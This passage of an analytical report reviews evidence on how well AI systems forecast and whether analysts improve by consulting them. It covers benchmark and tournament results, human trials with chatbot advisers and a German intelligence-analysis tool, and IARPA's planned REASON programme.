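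Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets constantly improving machines against two-year-old data on people. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute accepts that its statistical method for linking the old questions to the new ones becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

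Another objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork helps. This is a good reason to think they can do better than their ForecastBench score. But the benchmark already gets some of the benefit of a group because, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member.

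For intelligence and policy work, the most important objection is that the questions are unrepresentative. Even the market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A system that does well on these may do worse on a secretive government's intentions, where there is little data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is much more impressed by AI forecasters than Good Judgment is, but he also says nobody knows how well their success carries over to less traditional questions. These include conditional questions, which policy analysts often get, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

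### Do any entrants beat the market price?

ForecastBench provides a recent market price with each market question, so an entrant can score fairly well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the entrants added to the price. ForecastBench reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. For market questions, the formula is:

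Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*))

Here *d* is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's score on the same questions, so a negative *d* means the forecaster beat the market. *C* is the market's average Brier score over all market questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026.

| | *d* | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
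| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0 | 72.3 |
| Older price that forecasters saw | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which matters because a few of 527 entrants would look good by luck. Before the correction, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had one of 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, so its p-value is lower than it should be.

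The comparison also slightly disadvantages the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the entrants had only a less accurate price from ten days earlier. Even so, about 75% of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying that older price would have.

Changes in the index over time are also easy to misread. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although it was based on the same forecasts from 2024. It fell because the market questions had become harder, which raised *C*.

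Analysts often work on questions that have no market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price, and they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. But these models lack the research tools that the leading entrants use. On 76 market questions in the AIA backtest, a version of the system that could search but did not see the price scored 0.085, better than the price at 0.096 (lower is better). Good research can apparently make up for the lack of a market price, at least on questions that the press covers.

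### Live contests with professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs live tournaments that avoid two of Good Judgment's objections. Metaculus picks ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answer some of the same new questions as AI bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of about ten leading bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions.

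When an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If the professionals forecast 80%, a bot-team forecast of 79% scores about −1.3, and one of 65.5% scores −20.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
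| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals have led every time, but by very little in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. This implies the rough interval in the last row, so the professionals could still be several points ahead or behind. Metaculus similarly warns against mistaking the spring result for a tie.

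Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. In the spring, the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on questions that asked for a number (+3.5). Those samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He compares the cup to an exhibition match and does not think it proves that AI systems are as good as the best human forecasters.

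### In which direction do AI forecasts err?

The AIA backtest is the clearest evidence of underconfidence. Scaling helped most with forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, which were often on the correct side of 50% but too close to it.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were closest, but this was only one event.

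Murphy's results suggest that newer models may not need the same correction. He found no clear overall gain from recalibrating forecasts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recalibration improved Kimi K2.5's score on the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 points when it was not. Access to the crowd's forecast therefore seems to correct some of the same miscalibration.

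De Neufville also says that AI forecasters are sometimes too sure of their reasoning. Bot builders whom Metaculus asked for advice recommended guarding against overconfidence, but disagreed about whether to extremize forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. An agency therefore should not assume that its AI system is too cautious. If events that a system puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, changing those forecasts to 81% worsens their average Brier score by about 0.013.

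### A chatbot's answer and a tuned system's answer

An analyst who asks a chatbot for a probability usually gets the result of a single run with no recalibration. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.1221 on its own, worse than the 0.1076 scored by the AIA Forecaster, which is built on o3. Search matters even more for current events. In the live trial, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.3609 without search or market prices, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

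A model's forecast can also vary from run to run. When Murphy ran Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each market question, the answers had an average standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 3.0 points when the model kept a running summary of the evidence and its current probability. Without such a summary, an analyst who asks the same question twice could easily get answers ten points apart.

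Performance also depends on how a model is set up. Metaculus tested eight models at standard and higher levels of reasoning, and all eight did better at the higher level. In early 2025, Metaculus's own simple bots, which give a model some search results and a short prompt, finished first and second in successive tournaments. In spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173, behind more elaborate systems.

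Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The gap in accuracy may therefore close soon, but a chatbot's probabilities could still need recalibrating, as the AIA Forecaster's did.

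## Do people forecast better with a language model to consult?

An accurate AI system is useful to analysts only if they forecast better after consulting it. They might ignore good advice, accept bad advice or ask the wrong questions. In most trials so far, people who could consult a language model became somewhat more accurate. But in the two trials that also scored the model alone, people who consulted it were still much less accurate than the model. None of the forecasting trials described here measured calibration.

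### A good adviser and a deliberately bad one

In the largest trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to make six forecasts. The questions, put to them on 21 November 2023, were about the following month, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea and how many roubles a dollar would buy. Participants earned $5 and could win one of three $100 prizes for accuracy.

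Every participant had a chatbot and had to send it at least one message. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, without internet access. The researchers instructed one group's model to act as a superforecaster by starting from base rates, weighing the arguments on each side and often giving a range. They instructed the other group's model to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that was instructed not to make forecasts.

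To compare errors across questions, the researchers trimmed extreme answers and divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good adviser (24% lower) and 0.64 with the bad one (28% lower). Both advisers therefore seemed to help, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

Every group in the trial had a chatbot, because Schoenegger and colleagues wanted all participants to put in similar effort and thought people without one might rush. They acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out that consulting a language model is worse than consulting nothing, though they consider this unlikely.

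The trial also could not measure calibration, because participants gave only a single number for each main question. The good adviser often gave ranges, so the researchers could have asked participants for ranges too and checked how many contained the true figure. They collected probabilities only on three other questions, asked beforehand to sort participants by skill.

### How bad advice could help

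The table shows the forecasts each adviser gave when the researchers asked it directly, alongside the average errors of the people who consulted it.

| Question | Good adviser's own forecast | Bad adviser's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good adviser | People's error: bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
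| Sea arrivals in Europe | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bad adviser's own forecasts were worse on all six questions, but its users did better than the good adviser's users on three of them. The largest of these differences was on Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power behind the currency. Many participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher among the bad adviser's users than among the good adviser's, and closer to the truth.

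Without that question, the average error was 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good adviser and 0.47 with the bad one. The good adviser then did better than the bad one, as one would expect, but the bad one still seems to have helped. The confusion was a sensible reason to drop the question, but the researchers did so only after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

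Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Another explanation is that either adviser could give people a rough idea of the size of the answer. Most people don't know whether ten thousand or ten million commercial flights operate in a day, and an answer 46% too high would rule out most wild guesses. If everyone with that adviser had copied an answer 46% too high, their error of 0.03 would imply that the control group's errors had a standard deviation of about fifteen times the true figure.

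The median forecasts fit this explanation. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so an adviser that mainly prevents them should improve the median forecast much less than the average person's accuracy. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the researchers put the error of the median forecast at 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good adviser and 0.28 with the bad one. (These may instead be each group's median error, which would support much the same conclusion.) The bad adviser therefore seems to have prevented some very large mistakes while making typical forecasts worse.

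Analysts usually know the rough size of the numbers in their own field, so they have less to gain from being given a rough figure. A migration specialist, for example, would not be wrong about sea arrivals by a factor of a hundred, but could still lose accuracy by moving towards an adviser's biased forecast.

### A chatbot compared with a web search

A smaller, in-person trial at the University of Auckland in September and October 2023 recorded people's predictions before they got any help. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, asked 223 people, mostly students, to predict the results of an unpublished experiment in which 7,665 participants rated a man or woman who had reacted to a problem at work with or without anger. The forecasters predicted, in standard deviations, how anger would change ratings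 of traits such as competence and warmth. A forecast of −0.5 for competence meant that anger would lower the average rating by half a standard deviation.

The students had 25 minutes to make 24 forecasts unaided, then another 25 minutes to revise them. For the revision, 116 could question GPT-4 and 107 could search the web but not use a chatbot.

The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 in the chatbot group and from 0.30 to 0.28 in the search group. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant. The difference between the two improvements could be due to chance (p = 0.11), so the result does not establish that the chatbot was more useful than a search. The chatbot group's revised forecasts were more accurate than the search group's (p = 0.006), but its first forecasts had also been somewhat better.

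GPT-4 forecast much better than the students it advised. When Lippert and colleagues gave it the forecasting task fifty times without human help, its median squared error was 0.09, the same as that of 119 researchers who had made forecasts. Its help could therefore have cut the students' median error from 0.27 to about 0.09, but the actual improvement was only about a fifth of that. The students could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked, and Lippert and colleagues did not determine whether the students failed to ask for forecasts or rejected good ones.

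The students' average forecasts again suggest that help mainly improved their estimates of how large the effects would be. In the chatbot group, the average forecast's correlation with the true effects stayed at 0.92, so the group already had a good idea of which effects would be larger, but its squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. In the search group, the correlation stayed at 0.84 and the error fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

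### Three hundred executives and one share price

An experiment with about 300 managers and executives found that consulting ChatGPT made their forecasts worse (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, *Harvard Business Review*). According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to talk in small groups without it, and everyone made a second forecast.

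The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. When the month was up, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, and the peer groups' were more accurate.

However, everyone was forecasting the same price on the same date. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $140, then the ChatGPT users moved to about $145 and the peer groups to about $138. The peer groups would be more accurate if the price turned out to be $130, but the ChatGPT users would be if it was $155. Three hundred people are enough to measure how ChatGPT changed their forecasts, but one price is only one test of whether the change improved them, and a different month could have reversed the result.

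The evidence on confidence is firmer because it doesn't depend on what the share price did. People were more likely to give a forecast with decimals after consulting ChatGPT, and less likely to after talking to peers. Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat this precision as a sign of overconfidence and offer several reasons why a chatbot might encourage it, which a later section covers. Decimals are a crude measure of confidence, though, because someone who copies $143.27 from a chatbot may not be any surer of it than someone who writes $140. Asking for a 90% range would have measured confidence better, but checking those ranges against one price would still be a very weak test of calibration.

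The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that can look up current news. The experiment compared ChatGPT only with peer discussion, so it does not show how much people would have changed their forecasts if they had reconsidered them alone.

### Probability forecasts with newer models

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) used newer models and asked people for probabilities. She recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, for a pilot study. Participants discussed questions in teams of three, but each gave their own forecast. The 30 questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and covered economics, business and international relations. Each team answered ten.

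Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each had one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three types: "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The third row is the average of the three types, weighted by the number of people in each.

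| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI: | | |
| All three types | 42 | 0.136 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone (average) | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | | 0.035 |

Ming argues that a single average hides the differences between the three types. But people chose how to use the model, and a careful forecaster might have done well with any approach, so the fairest test of whether access to AI helped is to compare everyone who had it with everyone who did not. The difference is only 0.011 in favour of AI, and the scores with AI varied so much that it could easily be chance. As in Auckland, people with access to a model did much worse than the models alone.

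The result for Validators is worrying, because an analyst who has drafted a judgement may well use a chatbot this way. Their score of 0.317 is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Uncertainty can't exceed 0.25 and resolution can't be negative, so the calibration error must be at least 0.067. That implies a typical gap of at least 26 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. Luck could account for part of this gap, because only nine people made forecasts, on ten questions each.

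The scores also vary suspiciously little within some groups. Ming gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.144 to 0.150 for the average score without AI, which implies a standard deviation between people of about 0.009. But if someone says 80% on ten unrelated questions and has an 80% chance of being right on each, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 0.076. Ming acknowledges that the variation is low but does not explain it. She describes the study as preliminary and plans a larger one, which should show whether the pattern is real.

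Another thirty people used a model that asked them questions instead of giving answers. Ming classed 30% of them as Cyborgs, compared with 21% of those with ordinary models. The people who would probably have copied an answer if given one scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with this model at only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

### An AI agent that joins the discussion

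Another 2026 trial tested an AI agent that supplied facts instead of forecasts (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*). The researchers divided baseball fans into online groups of four or five to discuss that evening's games. On each question, half the groups had an agent that followed the conversation, identified missing information, searched the web and posted what it found. The researchers switched the agent between groups after every question, so each group worked both with and without it.

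With the agent, groups picked the winner in 42 of 55 decided forecasts (76%), compared with 33 of 55 (60%) without it. The difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The agent also reduced the average error in forecasts of the winning margin, measured on a five-point scale, by 25% (p = 0.006). It made no clear difference to forecasts of whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line.

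Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only when people already know something about the task, and that these fans were mostly guessing about run totals. Run totals may also have been harder to predict, because bookmakers usually set the line so that either result is about equally likely, whereas many games have a clear favourite. The betting odds implied an expected accuracy of about 55% or 56% for the groups' picks of winners, but only 51% to 53% for their picks on run totals.

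The gain in picking winners may be partly luck. The 76% accuracy is far above what the odds implied, and a few minutes of searching would be unlikely to give casual fans such a large advantage over bookmakers. Several groups forecast each game, so the 55 results are not 55 separate tests. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the agent and the discussion software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

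The trial couldn't measure calibration because participants did not state probabilities. Instead, software estimated each group's position from its members' messages. In surveys after the sessions, 77% of participants said their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent, although the agent had not helped with the run totals, which made up half of the task.

### The trials compared

| Trial | Participants | AI | Compared with | Result | Calibration measured? |
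|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 991 people online | GPT-4-Turbo | Weaker chatbot told not to forecast | Errors 24% to 28% lower | No |
| Lippert and colleagues | 223 people, mostly students | GPT-4 | Web search | Error fell, but not clearly more than with search | No |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | About 300 managers and executives | ChatGPT | Discussion with peers | Less accurate on one share price | No, only use of decimals |
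| Ming | 77 students and other adults | Four models, up to Gemini 3 Pro | No AI | Brier score of 0.136 against 0.147 | No |
| Schumann and colleagues | Groups of baseball fans | Agent that searches the web | Same task without the agent | Better on winners, no gain on run totals | No |

None of these trials used intelligence analysts, though the next section describes a trial with soldiers. Only Ming's trial produced the probabilities needed to measure calibration. Her participants made about 420 forecasts with AI and 350 without, but the forecasts covered only 30 events, so any estimate of calibration would be rough.

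The trials also had different results on who benefits. Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters, though their test of skill was very short. In the SAGE trial, the statistical models seemed to help only the better forecasters. Ming found that among people with AI, those better at seeing other points of view were more accurate (a correlation of −0.32 with the Brier score), while reasoning ability made almost no difference (−0.08). Without AI, people who reasoned better were more accurate (about −0.45). The groups were small enough that the difference between the two correlations for reasoning ability could be due to chance.

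The models' age also matters. The two trials from 2023 used versions of GPT-4, but in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. Better advice could produce larger gains, but only if people use it. The students in Auckland made little use of a model that was already much better than they were.

### What happened among experienced forecasters

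Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. None of these trials tested that combination, but Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models had influenced experienced forecasters on Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecast just before November with its forecast after the start of February. If forecasters were copying chatbots, the crowd should have moved towards the language models' answers.

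The crowd did move that way, with a correlation of 0.20. But it was also moving towards the true outcome, as it should when news arrives, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. It also used answers from later models, such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Spiro thinks these forecasters were among the people least likely to defer to AI. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the models he tested, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model.

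Spiro also found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that asking all three is little better than asking one. The models probably share many mistakes, but this correlation exaggerates how much their mistakes overlap. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they had never read the same thing.

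### Picking up an AI system's level of certainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured how exposure to AI probabilities affects people's calibration, although it used medical images instead of forecasts. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

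Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, with calibration error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Its members gave less extreme answers than before but did not become clearly better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. High certainty was justified for a classifier that was right 94% of the time, but not for novices who were right about 70% of the time. If people pick up certainty from AI forecasts in the same way, recalibrating a system to report 81% instead of 70% could improve its forecasts while encouraging overconfidence in the analysts who read them.

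## What happened when analysts were given AI tools?

The forecasting trials tested students, executives and baseball fans rather than professional intelligence analysts. Nitzl and colleagues tested deepCOM, the German search and summary tool, on a group closer to real analysts, soldiers taking a master's course in intelligence and security studies. With the tool, the soldiers wrote considerably better answers, and their probability estimates were slightly closer to those of experienced analysts. The researchers did not compare these estimates with known outcomes, so the trial could not measure calibration.

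### Thirty minutes on a gas attack

On 4 April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition stronghold in Syria. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a place where insurgents stored or made the gas. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the attack and on the American missile strike that followed.

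The participants worked from 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were unrelated. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search for them would have returned all 50.

Thirty soldiers took part, but the researchers excluded one for technical reasons. Of the rest, 14 had deepCOM's AI functions. The other 15 used the same screen, but with a keyword search instead of the AI search and the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries. Nitzl and colleagues say that military analysts usually have only a keyword search because they must keep their texts in a secure environment, which would make the comparison realistic.

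Everyone had 25 minutes to write short answers to 21 questions, citing at least one source for each. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. The researchers marked the answers against those of the seven experienced military analysts, who had spent an average of 3 hours 49 minutes on the same task.

### Better written answers

The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points, and those without it averaged 11.5 (p = 0.007). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points for the difference, so the tool very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

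| Task | Type of question | With AI | Without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short factual | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| 3 | Short factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | Longer factual | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| 6, first part | Longer factual | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| 2 | Needs an argument | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
| 5 | Needs an argument | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
| 6, second part | Needs an argument | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |

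Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI functions help mainly with direct, factual questions, and help less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. A soldier could answer one of the short questions with one word, "insurgents", while the questions in the last three rows needed fairly long answers that weighed conflicting accounts.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the researchers sorted the tasks by how significant the differences were before looking for what the tasks in each group had in common. By total points, the soldiers with AI scored 55% higher on the short factual questions, 91% higher on the longer factual ones and 40% higher on those that needed an argument. The last gain is smaller but could still be real, and a trial with 29 people would easily miss it. Two of the three tasks that needed an argument also came near the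 end, when both groups were running out of time.

Two trick questions revealed a more definite weakness in the AI search. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American strike, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answer to both was "none", but the AI search got both wrong because it always finds some passage that might answer the question. This could be a serious fault in intelligence work, where the absence of expected evidence is often important. The soldiers with AI still outscored the others on 20 of the 21 questions, including at least one of the trick questions, so the wrong answers don't seem to have misled everyone.

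### Probabilities closer to the experts'

The average gap between a soldier's probability ratings and the experts' was 0.85 with AI and 1.04 without it. The unit seems to be the standard deviation of the answers to each item, not steps on NATO's five-band scale. The gaps in the confidence ratings were above 1, and if those were steps on the three-level confidence scale, hardly anyone would have chosen the middle level.

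The difference in the probability ratings was only just significant (p = 0.047). A standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the significance depends partly on the choice of test. Almost all of the improvement came from two of the six tasks, where the groups averaged 0.66 against 1.05 and 0.64 against 1.11. On the other four, they averaged 0.94 and 0.98. The split between these two tasks and the other four did not match the division between factual and ambiguous questions.

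The answers can be checked for accuracy in one case. The soldiers rated the chance that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Nearly all the experts rated this "highly unlikely", and the soldiers with AI mostly agreed, while those without it rated it "unlikely" on average. Nitzl and colleagues treat the use of sarin as established, so the more extreme rating was also more accurate.

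The question of who released the gas is different because the experts were serving soldiers and the German government had publicly blamed Syria. The experts may well have been right, but they shared the official view, and the trial counted a soldier's move towards it as an improvement whether or not it was true.

It makes more sense to treat the experts' answers as what a well-informed person would conclude with plenty of time. The experts took more than seven times as long as the soldiers, so a tool that brings a half-hour judgement closer to theirs has probably saved some reading. Even if the outcomes had been known, the ratings would have been weak evidence about calibration, because all the statements concerned the same attack and its aftermath. Anyone who believed the wrong account of the attack could have been wrong about many statements at once.

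Nitzl and colleagues also take the difference between the experts' time and the soldiers' 30 minutes as a sign that AI can save time. That comparison is misleading, because the soldiers without AI had the same 30 minutes. Agencies make similar promises about speed. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief, for example, said that AI would finish work that takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Analysts could use the time saved to read more or to finish sooner, and the two choices might affect accuracy differently.

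### No clear change in confidence

The tool does not seem to have made the soldiers more confident. Their ratings of analytic confidence were about as far from the experts' with AI (1.09) as without it (1.04), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Across both groups, the soldiers averaged 2.02 on the three-level scale, while the experts averaged 2.38 and were more confident about every statement. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the soldiers in both groups felt they lacked the time to look at all the sources.

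This is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the tool avoids overconfidence. Two groups can be equally far from the experts while giving different ratings, and a trial this small could miss a moderate change. Any overconfidence would have shown up in each group's probabilities, not in these ratings, and the article doesn't report how extreme those probabilities were.

### How much weight the trial can bear

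The researchers tested the search, summaries and tagging together, so they could not tell which function helped. Users rated the summaries most useful for military analysis, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by the search at 3.4 and the tagging at 3.1. Three people stopped using the tags after noticing errors, such as a person labelled as a place. The tool as a whole scored 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the average is 68. These ratings are not a sign of accuracy, since students had also liked the software for analysis of competing hypotheses.

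One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, although the article declares no conflict of interest. The article also does not mention whether the people who marked the written answers knew which soldiers had used AI. That matters less for the probabilities, which needed no marking.

The soldiers were between 20 and 33 years old, and Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to see even more value in such tools. But experienced analysts might also see less, since a Syria specialist would already know much of what the search turned up. Fifty articles may be too few to show the tool at its best, because a person can get through that many with a keyword search but not several thousand.

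### REASON: comments on a draft report

IARPA, which paid for the forecasting tournaments, planned to test software that comments on an analyst's draft without writing the report. The programme to build it is called *REASON* (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). *SmartBook*, a system described in a 2023 paper, instead generates situation reports for analysts.

Steven Rieber, the manager of REASON, used to organise training for analysts. He told DefenseScoop, in *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, that analysts often had no time for structured techniques. With REASON, they would press a button in their word processor and get comments at once, much as they do from a grammar checker, and could ignore any they found unhelpful. The solicitation for the programme, which HSToday reproduced, asked each team of developers to build software that does three things:

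- finds relevant evidence, for or against the report's judgements, that the draft leaves out
- identifies strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning
- turns the results into comments that help the analyst improve the report

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the example of Curveball, who made up the claims behind nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. It also says that officials discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers about the signs of fabrication. Software that finds overlooked documents would not have solved that problem. A comment that a major judgement depended on one man might have helped more, if officials had acted on it.

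Rieber's own example concerns calibration more directly. An analyst presses the button, learns of a report that contradicts the draft, and becomes less confident in the judgement. This would help an overconfident analyst. If the report is sound, it would also help a well-calibrated one, because the analyst would be responding to new information.

It is harder to say what the analyst should do when the software finds nothing. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of a judgement. If the judgement is wrong, there is a 60% chance that the files contain a report against it; if it is right, there is still a 10% chance of a misleading one. Software that finds 90% of such reports would come back empty-handed 46% of the time when the judgement is wrong and 91% of the time when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's probability should then rise:

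(0.8 × 0.91) / (0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.46) ≈ 0.89

If the software finds only 30% of such reports, the same empty result justifies an increase to only about 83%. An analyst who doesn't know how much the software misses could easily become too confident. Developers therefore need to tell analysts how often the search misses reports, as well as how often its findings are useful.

### How IARPA planned to measure success

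IARPA set out much of the testing plan in its answers to bidders' questions. The software would search at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets, and could suggest up to eight additional pieces of evidence per report. Testers would compare its list with the best list they could assemble from their own search and all the teams' results. Relevant items would receive the most credit near the top of the list, and repetitive items would receive less. In the usual version of this scoring method, an item in third place gets half the credit it would get in first.

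The software could also identify up to eight strengths or weaknesses in a report's reasoning. IARPA wanted it to distinguish good reasoning from good or merely persuasive writing. This requirement is sensible because a language model can easily make a weak argument sound better without strengthening it.

Each of the programme's two phases would end with a "Final Exam", the only test involving human users. People working individually would produce reports with the software's help, and raters would score them on six of the official standards for American intelligence analysis: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

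Accuracy is only one of the six standards. If they count equally, a report that gains one point on each of the other five and loses two on accuracy still has a better average. The standard on uncertainty covers how well a report explains its uncertainty, not whether its probabilities are accurate. An analyst could explain a 90% judgement perfectly when 65% would have been right. In the British trial of analysis of competing hypotheses, more thorough written work did not come with more accurate probabilities, and such work could still raise REASON's score.

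*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes a way to check whether the official standards measure good reasoning. The method uses problems that IARPA developed for a programme on teams of analysts. Each contains all the information needed to solve it, so researchers can judge a solution without relying on the standards alone.

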